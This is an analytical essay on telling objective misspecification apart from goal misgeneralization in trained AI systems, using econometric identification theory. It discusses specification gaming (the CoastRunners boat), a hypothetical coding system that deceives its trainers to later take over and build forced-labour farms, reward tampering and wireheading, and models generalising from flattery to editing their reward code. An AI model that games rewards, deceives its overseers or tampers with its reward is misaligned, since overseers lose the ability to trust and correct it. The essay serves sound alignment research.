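# Can behavioural data distinguish objective misspecification from goal misgeneralization?

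## The two kinds of failure and why it matters which one occurred

Objective misspecification and goal misgeneralization are two explanations for why a trained AI system competently pursues something its designers did not want. In objective misspecification, the designers trained the system on a score that rewarded the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, the score was right, but the system learned to pursue a different goal that scored just as well during training and no longer did so later. The two failures need different fixes, but an investigator who sees only the bad behaviour often cannot tell which one occurred.

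### Policies, rewards and training

The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. A game-playing policy turns the pixels on the screen into button presses, and a chatbot's policy turns the conversation so far into the next piece of text.

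The training reward is the score the algorithm actually used. In a game, it is usually a few lines of code. For a language model, it often comes from human raters or from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict the raters' preferences.

Training covers a limited range of situations, called the training distribution. Deployment, the use of the finished system, brings situations that training did not include. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that once training ends, a system's actions no longer depend on the objective used to select it. High reward in training is therefore evidence about behaviour in similar situations, and weaker evidence about behaviour anywhere else.

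### Three objectives and two gaps

People use "the goal" of such a system to mean three different things. The intended objective is what the designers want the system to pursue, whether or not anyone has written it down. The training reward is the score just described. The learned goal is the goal that best describes what the trained policy competently pursues. It summarises the policy's behaviour and doesn't imply that the network stores a goal.

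Objective misspecification occurs when the training reward differs from the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that differs from the training reward, and the difference shows in new situations.

The distinction goes back to Hubinger and colleagues, who called closing the gap between intention and reward the outer alignment problem, because the gap lies between the system and the people outside it. The inner alignment problem lay within the machine learning system. It covered only networks that search through possible plans and rank them by an objective represented inside the network, which they named the mesa-objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement of an internal search and applied the term "goal misgeneralization" to any learned system that competently pursues an unintended goal despite correct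 feedback in training. It also sorted objectives into three types, following a 2018 scheme by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team. The vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

| Term | Shah and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | Ideal objective ("wishes") | The programmers' intended goal |
| Training reward | Design objective ("blueprint") | Base objective |
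| Learned goal | Revealed objective ("behaviour") | Behavioral objective |
| Objective misspecification | Outer misalignment, specification gaming | Failure of outer alignment |
| Goal misgeneralization | Inner misalignment | Failure of inner alignment, for networks that search |

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses "intended objective" to mean the training reward itself, which can confuse readers. This does no harm in the paper's experiments, where the intended objective and the training reward coincide, but it hides the first gap, which is the difference between them. More recent documents make the same distinction between failures in slightly different terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", while Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety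 and Security* (2025) calls the first failure "specification gaming".

### A boat and a coin

The standard example of a bad reward is the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and trained an agent on it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

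The agent learned to do what the score rewarded, and did it better than people do, so the learning itself did not fail. DeepMind (2020) attributes the flaw to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a result so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, this means that whatever the agent gains by approaching a place, it loses again by leaving, so going round in a circle gains nothing overall. The targets in the lagoon lacked this property, because the agent gained reward from them on every lap.

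The standard case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward only for reaching the coin, which sat at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

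Here the reward matched the intention throughout, and the agent would have been rewarded for getting the coin wherever it lay. But in training, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward. Running right was a proxy, a goal that agrees with another on most training inputs and departs from it elsewhere. Since the rewards could not favour either goal, which one the agent learned depended on the inductive bias of the network and its training method, meaning their tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the rewarded goal, or when it gives more frequent signals of success.

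### Failures of competence

The boat and the CoinRun agent both act competently, whereas in a capability failure the system behaves incompetently in a new situation. Shah and colleagues show the contrast with a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it had a capability failure, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. Its score fell far below that of an agent moving at random. The main reason to distinguish the two kinds of failure is that skill makes a wrong goal more harmful.

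Poor learning can also look like the result of a bad reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool, describes an agent on a grid of 25 squares that should walk eight steps to a goal worth 10 points. Pits lie four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. The agent loses a tenth of a point per step, and each step of delay reduces the value of a later reward by 5 percent. Jueng changed the reward for a pit from −10 to +5, and the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs.

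The agent failed here because it explored too little, although Jueng at first blamed a misspecified reward. Under the edited reward, the route to the goal was still worth 6.38 from the starting square, while the route to a pit was worth only about 4.0. The agent settled for the nearer reward because the pit kept ending episodes before it could discover the goal. Jueng then raised the pit reward to +20. The agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this time that was the best policy available, worth 16.86. The best policy switches from the goal to a pit at a pit reward of 7.774, so the same final behaviour comes from a fault in exploration below that value and a fault in the reward above it. Calculating the best possible policy distinguished the two cases, but that calculation is easy on 25 squares and out of reach for most deployed systems.

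### Why the repair depends on the diagnosis

A bad reward calls for better feedback. For the boat, OpenAI proposed having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having people rate its runs. It suggested that even a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. It also proposed inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, where the aim is usually to finish the race.

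A bad generalization calls for different training data or a different inductive bias. For CoinRun, the obvious fix is to vary where the coins are placed during training, so that running right no longer earns full reward. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several learned functions that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when their outputs differ. They concede that varying the data requires someone to anticipate which kind of variety will matter, and that an enormous number of features stay fixed throughout any training run.

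The repair for one kind of failure does not fix the other. Specifying the reward for reaching the coin more carefully changes nothing while the coin always sits at the end of the level, because running right still earns the same reward. Training the boat on more racecourses under the same scoring rule would not fix its behaviour either, because circling will still score well wherever a cluster of targets reappears quickly enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains this difference in terms of incentives. An agent that copes badly with new conditions could get more reward by coping better, so further training in those conditions pushes it in the right direction. A faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault, and further training can entrench it.

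General improvements to a system can also make some failures worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans using two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and one that predicts the reward they will bring. Better prediction of consequences should reduce capability failures, but if the reward predictor is biased, it also makes the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

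Recent experiments on language models suggest that inferring the cause from whichever repair works is risky, because a change in the data can offset a bad reward, and correct labels do not guarantee good behaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that leaves a flawed training signal as it is. The researchers generate answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model as though those answers had followed instructions permitting it. The models learned less of the misbehaviour that the signal mistakenly rewarded, such as writing code to fit incorrect tests. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers prompted a model to cheat, discarded every answer that did, and trained on the remaining honest answers with the prompt removed. Cheating increased, apparently because the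 reasoning that accompanied the honest answers still focused on cheating.

### Do the two explanations predict different data?

The boat and the coin are easy to classify because the researchers knew the reward and could rerun the game. Failures in language models are harder to classify. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. One is goal misgeneralization: the fine-tuning may have consisted mostly of innocent questions, so that giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, and the model carried this behaviour over to harmful questions. The other is that the reward itself was wrong, because OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and they may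 have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were just noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case open. The shoplifting advice is consistent with either explanation, but the ratings on similar questions during training might have shown which was right.

Two imagined coding assistants show the same thing more starkly. Both learn the goal of getting people to accept their code changes, whatever the quality. In the version by Shah and colleagues, programmers trained the assistant by picking the better of two changes, and the story counts as misgeneralization. In the version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the assistant was rewarded for the number of changes that went live, and the document lists that reward as one possible cause. The two assistants could behave identically at work, even though their training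 rewarded different things.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it. In an experiment that the DeepMind document cites, models that had earned reward for minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward. The flawed reward reinforced the minor gaming, which then generalized to tampering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues for tracing a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, instead of blaming the objective by default.

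Econometricians call this an identification problem. If two explanations predict the same observations with the same frequencies, no amount of that data can separate them. For the boat and the CoinRun agent, the predictions do differ. Under the training reward, the boat's bad episode scores high, while the CoinRun agent's scores nothing because it missed the coin. During training, the boat was already circling, while the CoinRun agent seemed faultless. Varying the coin's position in training changes the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but adding racecourses with the same scoring should not change the boat's. Besides a recording of the failure, each of these comparisons requires the reward, the training history or the means to train again.

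## Choosing a definition before looking at data

Even an investigator who has the reward, the training history and the means to retrain the system needs a definition that separates the two failures. Researchers have distinguished them in at least three ways: by the score the bad behaviour would earn, by the quality of the feedback during training, and by the cause of the behaviour. All three definitions classify the boat and the CoinRun agent as expected, but they can classify harder cases in opposite ways. Two people may therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about which failure it was. Econometricians avoid this problem by defining the quantity they want before they ask whether any data could reveal it.

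Most participants in this debate use the older labels, "outer" for objective misspecification and "inner" for goal misgeneralization.

### Three definitions

The score definition comes from Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). It concerns a policy that earns high reward in training and is then put in a different environment without further training. Incompetent behaviour there is a capability failure. If the policy behaves competently but undesirably, the investigator scores its behaviour with the original training reward. A high score makes the failure outer, as with the boat, and a low score makes it inner, as with the CoinRun agent.

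The word "undesirably" keeps the categories apart, because without it a policy that ignored a bad reward and did what people wanted would count as an inner failure. The definition requires someone to apply the training reward in the new environment. This is easy when the reward is very general or the environments are alike, as when a Go program moves from playing other programs to playing people. After a larger change, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human raters, and Ngo concedes that this blurs the distinction.

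Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, described the feedback definition in 2023. It classifies a failure by the feedback given on the actual training data, leaving out situations that never came up in training. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. The investigator must still guess what reward the system would have earned for actions it could have taken in training but did not, such as a coding assistant declining to add a feature because it would open a security hole. For a system that keeps learning while in use, Shah suggests picking a moment, such as when it begins to carry out a harmful plan, and treating everything before that moment as training.

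Ngo also proposed a causal definition. The policy's behaviour in the new environment depends on the rewards it received in training and on its inductive bias, not on how anyone would score it there. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause, and inner if inductive bias was. Both contribute to every action, so the distinction is a matter of degree. Ngo suggested measuring it by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have prevented it, and clearly inner if the bias was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped.

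Let r be the training reward, x the new situation and a the bad action. The score definition depends on r(x, a), so applying it requires only the reward and a record of the failure. The feedback definition depends on whether r matches some standard of good feedback, g, on the situations and actions in the training record, so applying it requires that record. The causal definition depends on whether the system would still have done a in x after training on a corrected reward, r′, so applying it usually requires retraining the system or a good estimate of what retraining would produce.

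The shoplifting advice from InstructGPT shows how the definitions can classify the same failure differently. Suppose the fine-tuning data contained only innocent questions. Raters told to put helpfulness first might have rated the advice highly had they seen it, which would make the failure outer by score. But their ratings of the answers they did see were fine, which makes it inner by feedback. It is probably inner by cause too, since rescoring answers to innocent questions would not obviously have taught the model to refuse harmful ones.

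### The pull-request quiz

Shah tested researchers' intuitions with a quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. In Scenario 1, programmers reward the system by merging each pull request they judge useful, and their judgments are correct throughout training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. Scenario 2 is the same, except that the system notices it is in training and writes useful pull requests to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

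Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about the scenarios. A majority called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost everyone called Scenario 2 inner misalignment. But Scenario 2 is Scenario 1 with more information, so if Scenario 2 is clearly inner misalignment, Scenario 1 must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous. The three definitions give the following results.

| Definition | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
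|---|---|---|
| Score in the new situation | Outer or inner, depending on how one extends the reward | The same |
| Feedback in training, judging outputs only | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback in training, judging outputs and reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Cause | Open | Probably inner, if rewards depend only on outputs |

Even someone who knows every detail of the story can't use the score definition to say firmly whether the failure is inner or outer. If the reward was how useful a programmer would judge the change to be, the print statements score low and the failure is inner. But they score high, and the failure is outer, if the reward was the probability that a programmer would merge the change. The two descriptions always agreed in training because programmers merged exactly the useful changes.

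If we classify the failures by whether the feedback was good, the answer depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs, both failures are inner, because the programmers rewarded only good pull requests. If it means rewarding good outputs that the system chose for good reasons, the programmers in Scenario 2 gave bad feedback every time they rewarded a trick. Scenario 1 is ambiguous under this second standard because the story leaves out the system's reasons.

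Scenario 1 remains undecided under the causal definition because we don't know what different rewards would have done. Scenario 2 is probably an inner failure, since a system that behaves well to win trust can earn full reward however its pull requests are scored. New training methods could change this. Ngo mentions speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's internal activations as well as its actions. If such a reward could have penalised the plotting and prevented the farms, the same failure would count as outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage of the definition, because a failure traceable to the reward is easier to fix.

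None of the definitions clearly classifies Scenario 1 as "outer" and Scenario 2 as "inner". Shah suspects that people say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the model's reasoning, although most failures involve both. They may also treat deliberate deception as the mark of inner misalignment. More charitably, they may have assumed that Scenario 1 would have mentioned any deception. One reader defended a version of the majority's answers, arguing that Scenario 1 was ambiguous but more likely outer when classified by cause. That position is coherent, because a new fact can reverse a judgement of probability. The quiz was small and informal, and participants changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence that people use the terms loosely than that they are deeply confused.

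### Objections to the definitions

The main problem with the score definition is that it uses a score the model never received. Shah objected that nobody knows what rewards people would have given in situations that did not occur. A reader replied that developers can often find out, by running the reward function or asking the raters, but that the answer is irrelevant because a reward nobody gave cannot have shaped the model. The reader is right about what caused the behaviour, but the hypothetical score still matters if developers continue training in the new situation with the same reward. A high score will then reinforce the bad behaviour, and a low one will discourage it.

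The feedback definition depends on what counts as good feedback, and the quiz showed how much that choice can matter. Chris Leong's *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to narrow tasks. Suppose a question-answering system gains reward for correct answers and loses it for incorrect ones, and it kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. This suggests an outer failure, because a reward that penalised kidnapping would have prevented it. But it also suggests an inner failure, because the reward seems entirely correct for answering questions, and many people feel that the system should have learned, without being told, not to kidnap anyone. If the system is general, the failure is outer, because avoiding kidnapping is plainly part of the job. For a narrow system, Leong proposes deciding in advance what the reward should cover and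 what the rest of the training process should cover.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defends the distinction by restricting it to rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. In *The Technical Alignment Problem* (2026), Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist" and notes that they include almost every reward in the reinforcement learning literature, from winning at chess to balancing a pole. With such a reward, an outer failure means that the system was rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure means that it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. Both pull-request scenarios are then inner failures, because the programmers never rewarded bad behaviour during training. The distinction also helps designers decide what to work on. Once a behaviorist reward accurately tracks the desired behaviour, replacing it with another behaviorist one can only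 make matters worse, so they should work on something else.

Byrnes accepts that the distinction sometimes fails when the reward also depends on the system's thoughts. Byrnes also expects purely behavioural rewards to make the brain-like systems at issue badly misaligned, and sees rewards that depend on thoughts as the only hope. The definition therefore works best for a kind of training that Byrnes advises against.

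The causal definition must account for failures with several causes. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) gives the example of a simulated hide-and-seek game where hiders used a glitch to throw a ramp out of the play area, depriving the seekers of a tool they needed to win. People usually blame the reward function, which rewarded the hiders for this, but the trick also depended on the simulation's faulty physics, and fixing either one might have stopped it. Changing the reward or the environment could each completely prevent such a failure on its own, so their shares of the blame need not add up to 100 percent.

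The same essay also looks for multiple causes in CoinRun, but less convincingly. It suggests that a bonus for reaching the coin quickly might have helped the agent learn the right goal. Because the coin was at the far right of every training level, though, the quickest way to the coin was also the quickest way to the end, and the bonus would have rewarded both goals equally. Listing several possible causes does not show that each one contributed. Still, overlap is common enough that *A misalignment taxonomy*, which distinguishes five sources of inner misalignment and two of outer misalignment, allows for several to operate at once.

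### Whether to sort failures at all

Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort arbitrary failures into outer and inner. When a failure mixes bad feedback with bad generalization, it is unclear how many pieces of bad feedback make it an outer failure, or which of several causes is the root. Shah thinks the two ideas are more useful for structuring a plan. Developers would first decide what good feedback means, then build a process that provides it. Finally, they would search for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix that behaviour by adding the situations to training or changing the system's inductive bias.

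Alex Turner also rejects the plan in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), arguing that fully aligning a system to a single kind of goal seems unnatural and unnecessary, and that nobody has ever observed it. A notice under the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2023) breaks the strategy Turner attacks into three steps: capturing what people want in a loss function (the quantity that training minimises), training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner holds that each step contains an unnecessary assumption or a serious and unnecessary difficulty.

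Investigators can accept Turner's criticism and still use the distinction for diagnosis. They can trace a failure to a bad reward without wanting to build a system that cares only about its reward. A commenter on Leong's essay similarly distinguishes outer and inner misalignment, which are threats, from outer and inner alignment, which are parts of a plan. For example, developers can guard against inner misalignment by containing a system they do not trust, without solving inner alignment.

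Shah's criticism is harder to set aside because it concerns diagnosis directly. But Shah suggests talking instead about things like feedback quality, the data distribution, and facts that the model knows and its overseers do not. The first two are close to the two sides of the feedback definition. Someone repairing a system must still find out which of them caused the failure, and can report that both did. Shah's objection is strongest against forcing every failure into exactly one category.

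### Are inner failures really outer ones?

John Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) argues that most supposed inner failures are outer ones. Wentworth takes outer alignment to mean that doing well in training is a good sign of doing well in deployment, for every possible system. Let π* be the policy that earns the most reward on average over the training distribution:

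π* = argmax_π E[Σ_t r_t]

Suppose that training produces a policy that works against the designers' wishes. If this policy is optimal in the sense above, the training objective gives its highest score to a bad policy, which is an outer failure. If it is not optimal, the learning algorithm failed to find an optimal policy. So if outer alignment holds, an inner failure can arise only from imperfect optimization.

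Wentworth illustrates this with human evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce anyone's reproductive success in the ancestral environment, where the pill did not exist, but it does now. Wentworth calls this an outer failure, because success in the old environment was a poor guide to success in the new one. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent's behaviour is an outer failure, because running right earned full reward in every training level. Deceiving trainers until deployment is also an outer failure if the system's behaviour in training was optimal. Inner alignment failures are then only the cases in which something exploits a weakness in the search itself. For example, some genes bias reproduction so that offspring are more likely to inherit them, and these genes can persist even when they make the organism somewhat less fit.

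Ngo objected that no training environment matches deployment exactly, so in practice Wentworth's definition would make every problem an outer one. Wentworth replied that the environments need not match, as long as the training method works despite the changes that matter. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper that introduced the terms, pointed out that his definition of outer alignment concerned only the objective, assuming unlimited data. That definition leaves out generalization and makes deception always an inner failure.

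In a later update, Wentworth concluded that the disagreement came from the definitions. Hubinger and Ngo were counting generalization errors as inner failures whether or not the system contained its own optimizer. Wentworth accepted this division as reasonable but thought the names were misleading. The remaining argument is that a good objective, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee alignment. This gives investigators a useful checklist, with separate checks for the reward, the range of training situations and the quality of the search. The grid-world agent that settled for a nearby pit when a better route to the goal existed failed the check on search quality.

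### Reward tampering

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by hacking the computer that calculates it. An agent that does this may record a very high score for behaviour that the original reward function would have scored very low. Under the score definition, the failure then counts as outer by the recorded score and inner by the original function. Ngo thinks neither label fits an agent that learns the goal of hacking a badly protected reward, and puts tampering in a third category. Ngo doubts that tampering often explains how systems first acquire bad goals, because it is such a complicated strategy that mostly agents that already have bad goals would attempt it. The exception is an agent that learns to manipulate its human supervisors during training, but Ngo thinks investigators can usually treat this manipulation like other misbehaviour.

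Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as what goes wrong when training fails to update a system's desires, and specification gaming as what goes wrong when training updates them for the worse. On this account, wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, is a special case of specification gaming and therefore an outer alignment failure.

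*The Technical Alignment Problem* shows why that label is awkward. Byrnes considers a system with a value function, a learned component that estimates how much reward a plan will bring, and defines inner alignment as the accuracy of those estimates. If the estimates are inaccurate, the system is inner misaligned by definition. If they are perfectly accurate, a plan to hack the reward looks extremely attractive, and the system will carry it out. An update that makes hacking look more attractive therefore improves inner alignment while making the system more dangerous. Byrnes recommends setting aside the two categories in this case and judging each update by whether it brings the system closer to what its designers intended.

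An investigator can follow Ngo and record tampering separately. It helps to record both the score the system received for the episode and the score an untouched copy of the reward function would have given. A large gap between them is a sign of tampering, but it doesn't show how the system came to want to tamper. The cause could be bad feedback on earlier, smaller tricks or good feedback that generalized badly.

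### Which definition to use

Someone deciding on a repair should use the causal definition, because whether a different reward would have prevented the failure is nearly the same question as whether changing the reward will fix it. If retraining is too expensive, the feedback definition is a reasonable substitute, since its classifications match the available repairs, as Shah points out. It can mislead when the training record contains bad feedback that had nothing to do with the failure. The score definition is a poor guide to repair, because if the reward was wrong only about situations that never arose in training, correcting it there and repeating the same training will produce the same system.

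The feedback definition is better for assigning responsibility because it concerns what the people running the training actually rewarded. Those involved should settle the standard of good feedback and Leong's division of duties between the reward and the rest of training before they look at the record. Otherwise each team can pick the standard that clears it. The causal definition is too harsh for this purpose because some change to the reward might have prevented a failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

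How to predict the next failure depends on how the reward function scores the bad behaviour. If the score is high, one can look for other strategies that the reward function would rate highly, although, as Byrnes notes, nobody will anticipate all of them. If the score is low, the reward function is much less useful for prediction, because what the system learned may depend on its inductive bias, its training environment and even the random seed of the training run. The forecast then has to come from testing the system in new situations.

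## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

An investigator with only a recording of the failure cannot apply any of the three definitions. Collecting more examples of a trained AI system's behaviour would not reveal how it came to behave that way, for the same reason that economists could not infer demand curves from market records.

### Supply and demand

A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price, and a supply curve shows how much sellers would offer. Market records show only the prices and quantities at which the two curves crossed. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, explained that a line fitted to such records may approximate either curve, depending on which moved more.

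In a hypothetical market for wild berries, buyers want q = 12 − p + u baskets at price p, and pickers bring q = p + v baskets. Nobody records the demand shift u, such as a change in taste, or the supply shift v, such as a shortage of pickers. Each shift is +2 or −2 with equal probability, independently of the other, so four kinds of market day are equally common.

| Demand shift u | Supply shift v | Price p | Baskets sold q |
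|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 6 | 8 |
| +2 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| −2 | +2 | 4 | 6 |
| −2 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points is flat and resembles neither curve. If demand had never shifted, every point would have fallen on the demand curve, as Working's argument implies.

Recording more days does not help. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Adding two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation gives q = 8 − p/3 + u′, where u′ = (2u + v)/3. Adding two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply gives q = 4.8 + p/5 + v′, where v′ = (2u + 3v)/5. The first mixture slopes down, as a demand curve should, and the second slopes up, as a supply curve should. Every day's price and quantity satisfy both mixtures, so no amount of such data can reveal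 the mixing. An investigator could detect it only by making a further assumption, such as that the shifts in demand and supply are independent, which u′ and v′ are not. Mistaking the first mixture for the demand equation would lead to wrong predictions. If a tax raised the price to buyers by 3, sales would fall by three baskets according to the true demand equation, but by only one according to the mixture.

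Records of rain can identify the demand curve. Suppose that on wet days the pickers bring four more baskets at any price, while buyers want the same number as on dry days. The average dry day has a price of 6 and sales of 6, and the average wet day has a price of 4 and sales of 8. The line through those two points is q = 12 − p, which is the true demand curve. The forged curve predicts average sales of about 6.7 baskets at a price of 4, so it does not fit the wet days. The prankster could repair it only by adding a term for rain, which would violate the assumption that rain does not affect buyers. The supply curve remains unknown because nothing on record shifts demand alone. As Koopmans stressed, the method works only if rain affects supply and does not affect demand.

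Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, put the problem in general terms. A structure S is a complete account of how the data arise. It consists of equations with their numbers filled in and a probability distribution for everything unobserved. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observable data y, written H(y | S). Two structures S and S* are observationally equivalent if

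H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y.

A model is the set of structures that the investigator considers possible. A feature of the true structure is identified if it has the same value in every structure in the model that is equivalent to the true one. This definition assumes perfect knowledge of H, so identification is a separate problem from the errors of small samples. One feature can be identified even when the rest of the structure is not, and someone diagnosing an AI failure needs only one feature, the type of failure.

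Koopmans and Reiersol also warned researchers not to choose assumptions just to identify what interests them. Adding assumptions can always make a quantity identifiable, but the assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject.

### Two structures behind one policy

The behaviour of a trained system, like a market price, has more than one source. Write the trained policy as

π = L(r, D),

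where r is the training reward and D is the set of training situations. L is the learner, meaning the network and its training algorithm, including their inductive bias. The observable data are what π does in each situation. The investigator wants to know how far r was at fault and how far the system generalized badly from a reward that was right.

Let g be a reward that scores behaviour exactly as the designers intend. Suppose that π does as well as possible by g in every training situation and misbehaves elsewhere. Two structures can then produce it:

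- **Structure A.** The reward r_A agrees with g on all training inputs, but elsewhere it gives its highest score to the misbehaviour. The learner finds the policy that maximises r_A everywhere.
- **Structure B.** The reward is g itself. Many policies earn full reward in training, and the learner's inductive bias selects π from among them.

Both structures yield the same policy π, so they produce the same behaviour in every situation, including untested ones, and no behavioural test can distinguish them.

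For example, suppose an agent starts on the middle square of a five-square corridor, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. In training, a coin always lies at the right-hand end. In structure A, the agent earns 1 point for finishing at the right-hand end. In structure B, which the designers intend, it earns 1 point for finishing on the coin. After training, someone moves the coin to the left-hand end, and the agent walks right.

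| | Training: coin on the right | New situation: coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Walks right | Walks right |
| Score under the right-end reward (A) | 1 | 1 |
| Score under the coin reward (B) | 1 | 0 |

Under structure A, the learner maximises the right-end reward even in situations where it never received any. Either it has the formula for the reward and plans with it, or it sees only the points it earns and its guess about new situations happens to match the formula. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, but the difference between them will matter for the causal definition.

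This construction works because both objectives have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call such a training environment ambiguous between the two objectives. They prove that if a training method has no preference among the agents that perform optimally in such an environment, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The corridor meets a stricter condition, because the two rewards give the same score to every action in training, including the bad ones. If the right-end reward also deducted a point for finishing on the left, walking right would still be best in training, but a log of the agent's early mistakes would show −1 where the coin reward gives 0.

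Collecting more behaviour does not help decide between A and B. In Bayesian terms, observing π multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to π. Those probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about physics, where being unable to decide is harmless because either of two theories that always agree can be used to make predictions. With a faulty AI system, the starting odds matter because A and B require different repairs.

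Testing language models poses a further difficulty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats alignment testing as an identification problem and argues that more data from the same testing regime cannot resolve it, because the results depend partly on how the model responds to being tested. Two models could pass the same tests and act differently outside them. Observing the models in other settings could in principle expose that difference, but it could not distinguish A from B, which behave identically in every setting.

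### What each kind of information identifies

Under the score definition, the failure is classified differently in structures A and B. It is objective misspecification with the right-end reward, which gives it 1 point, and goal misgeneralization with the coin reward, which gives it no points. Under the feedback definition, both are goal misgeneralization because every reward in training was correct.

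Behaviour does not settle the question under the feedback definition either. Suppose, as a third structure, that the trainers had placed the coin on the left in half of the training levels and had still rewarded the agent for finishing on the right. The agent would have learned the same policy from feedback that was wrong half the time. A log of the training rewards would reveal this, because it would contain points for walking away from the coin. Once the parties agree on what counts as good feedback, such a log can settle the question under the feedback definition, though only for the actions the agent actually took. It cannot settle the question under the score definition, because A and B have identical logs. For that, the investigator must be able to apply the reward to the new situation.

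The causal definition requires still more evidence. Suppose an investigator has the log and the formula, and finds that the designers used the right-end reward. The investigator must still determine whether training with the coin reward on the same levels would have prevented the failure. If the learner planned with the formula, the coin reward would have prevented it, because the agent would have planned a route to the coin. But a learner that received only the points would have failed anyway, because it would have received the same points throughout training and nothing would have led it to a different result. The behaviour, the log and the formula are compatible with both learners, so telling them apart requires retraining, or knowing the learner well enough to predict the result of retraining.

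| What the investigator has | Score definition | Feedback definition | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |
| Also the recorded training rewards | Not identified | Identified for recorded actions, given a standard of good feedback | Not identified |
| Also a reward that applies to new inputs | Identified | Identified as above | Not identified |
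| Also the ability to retrain | Identified | Identified as above | Identified for the changes tried |

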